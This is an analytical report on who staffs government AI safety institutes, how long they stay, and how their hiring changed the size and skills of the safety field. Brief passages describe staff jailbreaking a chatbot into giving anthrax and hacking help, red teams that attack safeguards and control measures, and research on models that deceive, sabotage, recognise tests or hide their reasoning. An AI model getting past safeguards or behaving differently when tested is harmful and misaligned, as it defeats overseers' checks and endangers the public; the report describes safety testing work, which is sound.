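| Nonprofit | Paul Christiano, head of AI safety, US | Alignment Research Center | 2024 | OpenAI Foundation board, 2026 |
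| University | Nitarshan Rajkumar, policy adviser, UK | PhD student | 2023 | Left in August 2024; next job not known |
| University | Yarin Gal, research director, UK | Oxford | 2023 | Had kept his Oxford post |
| University | David Krueger, research director, UK | Cambridge | 2023 | University of Montreal and Mila |
| University | Chris Summerfield, research director, UK | Oxford | 2024 | Still there in November 2026 |
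| University | Asa Cooper Stickland, research scientist, UK | New York University | Not given | No departure known |
| University | Rob Reich, senior adviser, US | Stanford | 2024 | Stanford, 2025 |
| University | Adam Russell, chief vision officer, US | University of Southern California | 2024 | Not known |
| University | Jan Brauner, AI safety unit, EU | Oxford and RAND | Not given | No departure known |
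| University | Alessandro Abate, lead scientific adviser, EU | Oxford | 2026 | No departure known |
| Security agency | Adam Beaumont, interim director, UK | GCHQ | 2025 | GCHQ, 2026 |
| New graduate | Xander Davies, red team leader, UK | Harvard, as a student | Not given | Still there in May 2026 |
| Government | Elizabeth Kelly, director, US | White House | 2024 | Anthropic |
| Government | Friederike Grosse-Holz, AI Office staff, EU | UK institute | Not given | No departure known |

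This sample leans heavily towards senior and well-known people. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, but only 14 people in the table worked there, and about half of those 14 have left. Governments announce research directors in press releases, while a junior engineer's only public record may be a personal website. Cooper Stickland's career is public because he has mentored for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He took a doctorate at Edinburgh before his postdoctoral job in New York, according to MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*.

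Irving told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that the institute has "a much easier time" hiring talented junior people than senior researchers. If he is right, the table, which includes only one new graduate, greatly underrepresents the institute's early-career staff.

The table probably undercounts security agencies too, because intelligence staff rarely publicise their careers. The Indian Express listed British intelligence agencies first among the places the institute recruits from, followed by universities and technology companies. But the AI Security Institute says its technical staff have experience in industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, while its policy, operations and strategy teams have experience in national security, among other fields. Both descriptions could be right if most people from the agencies do non-technical work. Beaumont is a partial exception, since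 he had led an AI research laboratory, according to the government's biographical page *Adam Beaumont*.

A person's last job may also not show where they learned their skills. Christiano came to the US institute from a nonprofit but had run a team at OpenAI, and Summerfield came from Oxford but had worked with DeepMind. At least seven of the 24 had worked for or with a leading AI company at some point.

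### Why Geoffrey Irving joined and left

One of the two main reasons Irving gave in *Why I joined AISI* for leaving Google DeepMind was that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought many safety methods could eventually work, but each still had to pass important theoretical or experimental tests before anyone could rely on it. He therefore thought society might need to slow down or avoid some risky steps, which would require companies and governments to coordinate.

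His second reason was that very few senior researchers did technical work to support that coordination, so he expected to have much more influence at the institute than on a company's safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

Irving had also felt uneasy about his work at companies, because technical safety research there speeds up AI development as well as making AI safer. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. He still thought the benefits often outweighed the risks. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), he said that even companies that wanted to put safety ahead of commercial pressure were "not in a position where that's easy to do".

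Before he accepted the job, Irving asked what he would work on, since the institute already had people doing evaluations. Somebody replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024.

At first he spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in particular conditions. He estimated in *Reflections on AISI* that they made up about 80% of his early technical advice. In his first few days, officials also asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. By the end he spent 20% of his time on alignment and 80% across most of the institute's research teams.

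Irving announced in May 2026 that he would leave the institute for family reasons, and he had left by 29 June, after a little over two years. In an interview recorded that day, he told 80,000 Hours that his partner would be better off in the United States, and that London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the only two places where he could do his work. He planned to continue advising the institute. He didn't blame bureaucracy for his departure. He had found the institute less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, and said it had become only a little more bureaucratic as it grew.

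His new nonprofit, Resolution, studies how to align AI systems far more capable than people. Two members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined him as founders, and more of the team followed. That team had run the Alignment Project, so these departures may help explain why the institute did not expect to run a similar grant programme again in 2026.

Irving moved to California for family reasons. He could have joined an AI company there but chose a nonprofit, partly because he had changed his mind about research outside companies. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed then that most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside a company, where he could run larger experiments and get better access to frontier models, but in 2026 he called this view "a bad take".

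Irving still thinks some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full access to a frontier model's inner workings. But he argues that company researchers too easily conclude that this research matters most. He attributes this partly to groupthink and thinks it leaves their safety work in "a fairly narrow space". For example, companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them. Irving worries that experiments on today's models may not predict the behavior of much more capable ones, so he also wants Resolution to build mathematical models of those systems.

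When Irving published this, he was about to start an independent research organisation, so he had an obvious interest in the argument. But he was also admitting that his earlier view had been wrong, and he had spent two years at an institute where he could see what independent researchers could do.

Irving went further in the interview and said many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments. He argued that the companies already employ a lot of safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government or nonprofit. He expects a company would make up for some of the loss when a researcher leaves, even one who feels irreplaceable because nobody else is pursuing the same idea. He agreed that it would probably be bad if all the companies' safety researchers left at once.

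The argument is weakest for people whose research depends on access that governments don't have. Someone who studies the inner workings of an unreleased model could not continue that work at an institute that has never had such a model's weights. Irving answers that safety researchers have broad knowledge and could advise governments on many other subjects. That is probably true of most senior researchers, though some would not enjoy the change.

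### Xander Davies and the early-career route

Davies, the American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, had no long career in industry to give up.

The Indian Express described four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, it eventually gave them a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. Davies's team had also recently needed only about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips.

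A red-teamer at OpenAI presumably spends most of their time attacking OpenAI's models, whereas Davies can attack those of several companies. He also led a team at 25, when many researchers are still doing a doctorate. Irving wrote that few places offer people early in their careers a better combination of public service, advanced technical work and good mentors. Irving was recruiting for the institute when he wrote this, but Davies's job is consistent with it.

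The article did not name the San Francisco employer or say whether the job involved safety, or even AI, so his choice does not necessarily mean that an AI company lost a safety researcher.

### Did the institutes drain the nonprofits?

Government hiring could hurt small nonprofits the most. The Collective Intelligence Project lent both of its founders to the UK taskforce at the same time. Some of the taskforce's other early researchers had worked at Redwood Research or the Center for AI Safety. In 2024 the US institute hired Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Four of the 24 people in the table came from nonprofits, which is probably a larger proportion than nonprofits' share of AI researchers in 2023, since companies and universities each employed far more.

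The British and American government institutes also recruit in the same job market as nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, because they all want people who can test frontier models for dangerous abilities. These people can easily get jobs at AI companies too. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026 and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Someone with his experience could presumably have joined the UK institute as well.

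Some of these losses were smaller than they look. Siddarth and Huang were on secondment, so their nonprofit still employed them, and Chowdhury remained chief executive of Humane Intelligence. Christiano's departure must have been a serious loss to the Alignment Research Center, but its evaluation project had already become a separate organisation, METR, and the center was expanding in 2026.

The growth of other nonprofits is better evidence against a drain. Apollo more than doubled its full-time staff while working for the UK institute, and the competitors it complained about were in industry. METR also hired Engels, which shows that a nonprofit could still attract a researcher who had better-known companies to choose from.

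The institutes also hired people whom safety nonprofits were unlikely to have employed. Alex Remedios worked on a video game at Lionhead Studios, on Prime Video at Amazon, and on data dashboards at the software company Improbable, according to his website, *Alex Remedios*. He then ran a consultancy that built and operated computing systems for machine learning teams. At the institute he works on evaluations and on Inspect, its open-source software for running them. Jacob Merizian, who leads one of the institute's research areas, is a less clear case. He had worked on high-performance computing and on training language models. But he had also done research closer to AI safety, including on the inner workings of models, according to MATS's *Jacob Merizian*.

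Nonprofits may have gained influence through the institute. Irving told 80,000 Hours that other governments took more notice of research by METR or Apollo when the institute presented it alongside its own.

The institutes may still have harmed the nonprofits. A nonprofit that grew to 20 people might have reached 25 without competition from government, and one that closed after losing its best researcher probably wouldn't publish a progress report about it. Apollo was also selling evaluations to the institute, so it may not be typical. Better evidence would be a list of everyone who left each nonprofit, where they went, and who turned down its job offers.

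The institutes probably took a few important people from small groups in 2023 and 2024, when losing even one person could set a nonprofit back by months. By 2026 people were also moving in the other direction. Irving, Holness-Tofts and Pfau had left the UK institute for Resolution. Tom Reed, who had worked at the institute mostly on testing models before release, had gone to the think tank GovAI and then to 80,000 Hours. The table shows the same number of people, four, coming from nonprofits.

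Resolution could now compete with the institute for researchers. It wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and plans to hire experienced researchers who don't need a lot of mentoring. The institute already finds these researchers the hardest to recruit.

### Where people went afterwards

Kelly is the only person in the table known to have left an institute and taken a full-time job at a leading AI company. She is Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Before she became the US institute's director, she was an economic policy adviser, not a technical researcher.

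Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he may have kept his government job. Remedios was on Anthropic's fellowship programme while still working at the UK institute. Other researchers have probably left for companies without anyone reporting it, because newspapers cover a director's new job but hardly ever do so for an engineer.

Most of the people who went to universities already had posts there. Reich returned to Stanford after his sabbatical, and Gal had never left Oxford. Krueger went back to academic work but soon changed universities. According to the Cabinet Office, Leung is the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the UK government's AI Taskforce, and also has a new part-time position at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford.

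Governments also hire from each other. Grosse-Holz moved from the UK institute to the EU AI Office, and at least two people went from Brussels to London in 2025. These moves keep experienced testers in public service, but each one takes a tester away from another institute. Losing staff was a bigger problem for the AI Office, because its safety unit was small and it could replace people only with other EU citizens.

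Two researchers who left Google DeepMind's safety team in 2026 no longer wanted to work at a company, but neither joined a government institute. Engels chose METR. Bilal Chughtai, who resigned in September because he feared AI could kill everyone, wanted to help more people work on preventing a catastrophe. They are the kind of researchers Irving hoped governments would attract, though two people are too few to show a trend.

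### How long people stayed

At least rough start and end dates are public for 11 people who left a post at one of the three bodies. One of them, Chris Fall, is missing from the first table because his job immediately before US CAISI is unclear.

| Name | Body | Approximate stay |
|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | US | 4 days |
| Chris Fall | US | 3 months |
| Rumman Chowdhury | UK | 3 months after her appointment became public |
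| David Krueger | UK | 6 months |
| Rob Reich | US | 9 months |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US | 12 months |
| Adam Beaumont | UK | 12 months |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | UK | 16 months |
| Wout Schellaert | EU | At most 18 months |
| Geoffrey Irving | UK | 26 months |
| Jade Leung | UK | Almost 3 years full-time |

The median is about a year. Rajkumar's figure covers April 2023 to August 2024, but he may have started some government work earlier, since UKTN reported that he said on X he had spent two years in the civil service.

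A year is almost certainly too short an estimate for ordinary researchers. The table leaves out everyone who is still there, including Summerfield, who had been at the institute for almost three years by November 2026. Three of the 11 were American directors, whose jobs depended far more on politics than a research engineer's. Chowdhury, Krueger, Reich and Beaumont all had somewhere to go back to, and the UK taskforce had wanted Krueger only until the Bletchley Park summit.

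Leung and Irving, who both left jobs at AI companies, stayed for more than two years. The UK institute's 24-month contracts suggest that it expects many researchers to stay about two years. Some will renew and others will leave early, so the average stay could easily be between 18 months and three years.

### Moving between tester and tested

As director of the US institute, Kelly oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She later joined Anthropic. Officials who hope to work for a company have a reason not to antagonize it, though Kelly's move does not show that she was lenient with Anthropic.

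Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board revived the worry. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring senior officials to influence regulation. (The newspaper also wrote that Christiano had headed the government's testing agency, but he was its head of AI safety, not its director.)

Former testers could be useful to a company in other ways. They know which questions the institute asks and how it looks for weaknesses, so they could help the company train a model to pass the tests without making it safer. They may also have seen a competitor's unreleased model.

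The main reply is that governments need people from the companies. Hardly anyone else has worked on frontier models, and few would join an institute if it meant never working in industry again. Researchers who return to a company can also bring a better understanding of what governments fear. Christiano now sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, and his experience of government testing could make the company's own checks stricter.

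American and British testers also have less power to abuse than most regulators, because neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. But a good result still has commercial value, so a company would benefit from a tester willing to overlook a weakness. The UK institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, and security experts cited them widely.

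The reply is a good argument for hiring company researchers, but it does not justify letting them keep their shares or go straight from government to a former employer's competitor. Governments have rules to prevent both, but the rules make recruitment harder. Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares after joining the taskforce. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, his shares could have been worth up to 225 times as much, or somewhat less if Anthropic had issued new ones in the meantime. He told the *New York Times*, in the article that The Indian Express carried, that selling had been "expensive". A young engineer with most of her savings in company shares might refuse to sell hers.

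Remedios's two roles show why the worry also applies to ordinary staff. His work at the institute includes evaluating frontier models. On the Anthropic fellowship, he studies how to control Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in case it behaves in ways its users do not want. This is safety research, and the institute may benefit from what he learns. It is not publicly known whether the institute takes the obvious precaution of keeping him away from its tests of Anthropic's models during the fellowship.

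Staff departures to AI companies are more dangerous at the EU AI Office, because it can fine those companies. A specialist who leaves the office for a company under investigation would know what evidence the office had and which of the company's answers it doubted.

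## The effect on the number and skills of safety researchers

In 2026 the government institutes employed between 150 and 270 technical staff, probably 10% to 30% of the people doing technical AI safety work. Nobody has counted the field carefully enough to narrow the percentage. The institutes added fewer people to the field than they hired, because many of their recruits would have worked on AI safety anyway.

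The institutes also changed the mix of skills among safety researchers. The UK institute hired virologists, cyber security experts and behavioural scientists, and most of its technical work was testing. Probably only a small part of its staff worked on methods for making AI systems do what their developers intend.

### Estimates of the field's size

In a 2022 forum post, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people did technical AI safety research and another 100 did non-technical work such as governance. In a later post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he estimated about 600 and 500. He counted full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one.

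For the second count, McAleese listed the technical safety organisations he knew of and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. He called the final numbers intuitive guesses. They add up to 604 technical staff at the 67 organisations still active in 2025.

These guesses could be very wrong. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* combined three early estimates, including McAleese's. After small changes to how he categorised organisations, his 2022 count gave a mean of 267 technical staff, with a 90% confidence interval of 110 to 552. The upper bound is close to his total for 2025, so the two counts alone don't prove that the field doubled.

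The founding dates in McAleese's list are better evidence of growth. Organisations that began in 2023 or later had 243 of the 604 staff. Some of these people had moved from older organisations, but only three of the older organisations on the list had closed.

McAleese probably missed many people at the AI companies. He estimated 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. McAleese accepted that he might be underestimating Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had grown quickly, and that employees who only sometimes work on safety could add a lot to the total. He also listed only two independent researchers, so most of them must be missing. On the other hand, 20 of the 604 people he counted belong to the training programme MATS, and some of them presumably run it and do little research.

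Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept going up. In 2022 he estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his later count for that year was more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese had missed people in 2025 on the same scale, the true number would be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate.

McAleese replied that part of this was due to a change of method. His old model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The new one gives each organisation its current size in every year since it began, which overstates past staff numbers and so understates growth. A doubling of the 2025 figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit.

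| Year counted | Technical staff | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 300 | Not given | McAleese |
| 2022, recategorised | 267 | 110 to 552 | *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* |
| 2025 | 604 | Not given | McAleese |
| 2025, with the reader's correction | | 906 to 1,208 | Calculated from McAleese |

### How many work for the institutes

McAleese listed 50 technical staff at the UK institute, 8% of his total and more than at any other employer on his list. The institute reported a technical team of 100 that August, which would raise the field's total to 654 people and the institute's share to 15%.

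He listed the American center (10 people) and the EU AI Office (50 people) only among the non-technical organisations, and did not list the Japanese, Canadian or Singaporean institutes. An estimate for all the institutes in 2026 has to use the headcounts in earlier sections, and guesses where no headcount exists.

| Body | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 100 | 125 | "Over 100"; half of about 250 staff |
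| US CAISI | 15 | 40 | Half of 30 staff; two thirds of 60 |
| EU AI safety unit | 19 | 37 | Just over half the unit; the whole unit |
| Japan | 8 | 20 | A quarter to two thirds of 31 staff |
| All others | 10 | 50 | Guess |
| Total | 152 | 272 | |

The British row is the most reliable. It accounts for about two thirds of the low total and just under half of the high total. The last row is the least reliable, because an institute inside a large laboratory or university might report hundreds of researchers or very few, depending on whom it counts as staff.

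To work out the institutes' share, we also need the number of technical staff elsewhere in 2026. McAleese listed 554 people outside the UK institute in 2025 and found that the field was growing by 21% a year. At that rate, there would be about 670 in 2026, or about 1,340 if he missed half the field.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at institutes | 152 | 272 |
| Technical staff elsewhere | 1,340 | 670 |
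| Institutes' share of the field | 10% | 29% |
| Growth of the field since 2022 | 892 | 642 |
| Institutes' share of that growth | 17% | 42% |

The low case starts from 600 people, on the assumption that McAleese missed half the field in 2022 as well, and the high case starts from 300. The low case is probably closer to the truth, since the AI companies almost certainly had more safety staff than he listed. The comparison is also biased in the institutes' favor, because it includes all their software engineers and biologists but only those company employees who work mainly on safety.

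### Why hiring overstates the effect

An institute that hires 100 researchers adds fewer than 100 people to the field of AI safety, because some of the recruits were already in the field or about to join it. When an institute hires someone from a company's safety team, the number of safety researchers grows only if the company fills the vacancy with someone new to the field.

The net addition is the number of people working on AI safety because an institute hired. We can calculate it from three quantities:

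Net addition = H × (1 − d × (1 − b))

H is the number of people hired, d is the share of them who would have done safety work anyway, and b is the share of that group whose old employer replaced them with someone from outside the field.

Suppose that the institutes hire 100 researchers (H = 100), that 60% of them would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere (d = 0.6), and that the other employers replace half of those they lose with newcomers to the field (b = 0.5). The institutes then bring in 40 newcomers and the other employers bring in 30, so the field gains 70 researchers. The remaining 30 jobs disappear or go unfilled. These values of d and b are illustrative, as nobody has measured either.

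| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.3 | 70 | 85 | 94 |
| d = 0.6 | 40 | 70 | 88 |
| d = 0.9 | 10 | 55 | 82 |

If employers usually find replacements, it hardly matters where the institutes recruit. When employers replace 80% of the safety researchers they lose (b = 0.8), hiring 100 people adds more than 80 researchers to the field, even if 90 of the recruits would have done safety work anyway. If employers never find replacements, the same hiring adds only ten.

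A recruit's last job is a poor guide to d. A doctoral student who had never held a safety job might have been about to join Anthropic's alignment team, and someone recruited from a safety nonprofit might have been ready to leave the field.

An estimate of b can also be too low if it counts only the first replacement, because the field grows whenever the chain of moves ends with a newcomer rather than an unfilled job. If the UK institute hires someone from METR, METR might fill the job with a safety researcher from Google DeepMind, who is not new to the field. But if Google DeepMind then hires a physicist to replace that researcher, the field has grown by one.

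Both numbers probably depend on seniority. Geoffrey Irving found talented junior people much easier to hire than senior ones, and other employers probably do too. If an institute hires 70 junior researchers, with d at 0.5 and b at 0.8, and 30 senior ones, with d at 0.9 and b at 0.2, the juniors add 63 people and the seniors add about eight. The total of 71 is almost the same as in the first example, but nearly all the growth is at the junior level, and the senior researchers have mostly just changed employers.

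Counting people misses differences in skill. If a company replaces the leader of an alignment team with a recent graduate, the headcount stays the same, so the formula shows no loss. The formula also leaves out hiring delays. A small nonprofit might take six months to fill a job, and b is zero for that job until it does.

If the institutes' 152 to 272 technical staff had the same d and b as the first example, the net addition would be 106 to 190 people, or 12% to 30% of the field's growth since 2022. With d at 0.9 and b at 0, it would be 15 to 27 people, or 2% to 4%. The same headcounts are therefore consistent with the institutes being one of the main reasons the field grew or having almost no effect on its size. I find the first much more plausible because so many of their hires came from outside AI safety.

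### The specialists the UK institute hired

Wired-Gov published an early, fairly general list of vacancies at the UK body while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The list included research engineers, research scientists, software engineers and a chief information security officer. The research scientists were to work on tests of models' capabilities and safeguards, and on more speculative research into reducing risks.

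By 2025 the AI Security Institute had organised much of its research by type of danger. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six: cyber misuse, dual-use science (covering chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Two other groups worked on methods, one on making evaluations more scientific and the other on getting the best performance out of a model before testing it.

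Cyber security became one of the largest subjects. The institute had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations by the time it published the agenda. It also paired cyber experts with AI experts to probe models by hand, because automated tests often fail to show what a skilled attacker could get from a model. In a later *Expression of Interest* for its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, the institute invited cyber security experts and software engineers of any seniority to apply. Recruits would build "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for a model to attack, and test unreleased models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

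The chemistry and biology team has the widest mix of professions. In 2026 advertisements, the AI Security Institute listed its members as machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and policy specialists. The institute was also adding a small group of engineers, open only to UK nationals, to run the software that all the team's projects depend on. A virologist on this team probably had a d close to zero, since few other AI safety employers would have had a job for her.

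The AI Security Institute's human influence team studies persuasion, manipulation, flattery and people's emotional relationships with AI. It runs randomised trials, so it needs social scientists as well as programmers. One of its studies had more than 76,000 participants, according to Beaumont. The institute offered six-month jobs on the team to people such as recent master's graduates and early doctoral students. These jobs could bring newcomers into the field, although some will go back to other research afterwards.

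In July 2025 the institute also advertised for a leader of its criminal misuse work and an engineer to test how AI agents could help criminals, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported. For one test, staff and other government experts wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times, and used a language model to grade how much help each AI system gave. This work requires good software and knowledge of crime, but little knowledge of alignment.

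Several other teams do need alignment expertise. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its red team lists three parts. One attacks the safeguards against misuse, another looks for signs that a model is deceiving people or sabotaging research, and the third attacks "control measures", which are meant to prevent harm even if a model has the wrong goals. A separate model transparency team studies whether models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, or hide their real reasoning.

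### How much of the work is alignment research?

The institute does not publish the size of its teams, so the share of staff working on alignment can only be estimated roughly. Its agenda and job advertisements from 2025 and 2026 describe about 13 areas of technical work: the six dangers, the two groups working on methods, the three parts of the red team, model transparency, and alignment. If each area had the same number of people, about eight in a technical staff of 100 would work on alignment research proper.

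Adding the alignment and control red teams and the model transparency team raises the share to 4/13, or 31%. Their experiments count as empirical alignment research in the broad sense, but researchers who can find that a model deceives people may not know how to train one that doesn't.

The real shares could easily be half or twice as large. The institute has since combined cyber and autonomous systems in one team, and the core technology team, which is not among the 13 areas, builds tools for everyone. The proportions still fit the ten achievements Beaumont chose for his review of 2025. Five were about test results, testing methods, weaknesses in models or testing tools, and none was solely about the institute's own alignment research.

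The AI Security Institute's own labels suggest a more even balance. Its October 2026 job board listed the cyber and chemistry teams under "Risks" and the alignment and red teams under "Solutions". "Solutions" is a reasonable label for a red team, but most of the team's daily work is still testing.

### Did testing draw people away from alignment?

If most of the institutes' jobs are in testing, their hiring may have drawn researchers away from the harder problem of making models safer. An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous without making the next one safer. The jobs may also lead more students to specialize in testing, since students will learn the skills that employers advertise for.

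There is some evidence that the institutes drew safety researchers toward evaluation. On McAleese's list, the organisations devoted to evaluation all began in 2023, and by 2025 they had 100 of the 604 technical staff, or 17%. The list counts 50 people at the UK institute. If the institute had 100, the share would be 150 of 654, or 23%. Irving had led alignment research at Google DeepMind, but he spent most of his first months at the institute on safety cases. The institute's early contracts also gave nonprofits a reason to do evaluations.

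But other safety research did not obviously shrink as testing grew. McAleese counted 122 people in interpretability, more than in evaluation, and 57 of them worked at six groups founded in 2024. (He counted all of Anthropic's 40 safety staff as interpretability researchers, which is surely too simple.) The objection is also much stronger for machine learning researchers who could have worked on alignment than for the institute's many testers, such as bacteriologists, who would not have.

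The plan of the institute's alignment team contains an indirect reply to this objection. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a research agenda from May 2025, proposed breaking alignment into smaller problems and paying people from other fields to solve them. The team wanted complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists who were not yet working on alignment. It thought the number of alignment theorists could grow tenfold and they would still have known problems to work on.

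If that is right, testers and alignment researchers do not have to come from the same small pool. In the formula, d is zero for a game theorist who would never have worked on alignment, so paying her adds one full researcher to the field.

The team used debate as an example. To show that training by debate had made a system trustworthy, a developer would have to defend four claims: that the system had learned to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers when played well, that the system will behave similarly once people are using it, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. The second claim needs mathematics, and a known problem is that a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument so complex that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. The team was working on a new form of debate to get around this.

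The first and third claims need experiments on real models. The alignment team suggested, for example, that a red team could train bad goals into a model and other researchers could then apply an alignment method without knowing what the red team had done. If the bad behaviour remained, the method would have failed. Similar experiments had already exposed weaknesses in debate, so good testers can contribute directly to alignment research.

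Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had control measures in place when the institute began researching control, so its staff had to invent defences before they could attack them. This shows that testing a future risk can require researchers to design solutions too. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed systems that monitor for dangerous behaviour, though Irving did not claim that the institute's work was the reason.

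The institute also funded alignment research through the Alignment Project, whose grants could pay for perhaps 50 to 90 researchers at a time. These researchers and the eight alignment researchers on staff would make up 39% to 52% of a combined workforce of 150 to 190. This share is probably too high, because it leaves out contractors who do evaluations and includes grantees who would have done the same research anyway.

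The reply was more convincing in 2025 than by late 2026. Irving and several of the alignment team had left for Resolution, and the institute did not expect to run a similar grant programme that year. The alignment team's one vacancy in October was for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents. The people who left are still doing alignment research, but the institute has less capacity to recruit and advise outsiders.

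The institutes probably made testing a larger share of AI safety work without reducing the amount of alignment research. They may have slowed the growth of alignment research by hiring a few senior people who could have led alignment teams.

### Competition for researchers in 2026

The institutes' share of the field could now fall even if they keep all their staff. AI companies have promised to use outside auditors, who will need evaluators, and Resolution alone wants 40 to 80 people. If this demand raised growth outside the institutes from 21% to 35% over the next year while the institutes stayed the same size, their share would fall from 10–29% to 8–23%.

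The UK's extra £120 million could have the opposite effect. If the UK institute added 100 technical staff and the rest of the field grew by 21%, all the institutes together would employ 13% to 31% of the field. At £150,000 each, 100 people would cost £15 million a year. The institute could probably afford that if the money covers three years, but finding the people would be harder.

Competition also changes how much each hire adds. In 2023 a software engineer who did not join the UK taskforce might well have stayed out of AI safety. An experienced red-teamer who turns down the institute in 2026 can probably get a similar job at a company or an auditor, so d, the share of hires who would have worked in safety anyway, is likely to be higher. But well-funded companies can also train newcomers to replace the people they lose, which raises b, the share of those people who are replaced by newcomers.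 If d rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and b from 0.3 to 0.7, the net addition from 100 hires would increase from 65 to 76. If d rose but b stayed at 0.3, it would fall to 44.

Some of the new competition comes from the British government. It will spend £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lab will probably recruit biosecurity experts and software engineers with security clearance, whom the institute also needs for its chemistry and biology team.
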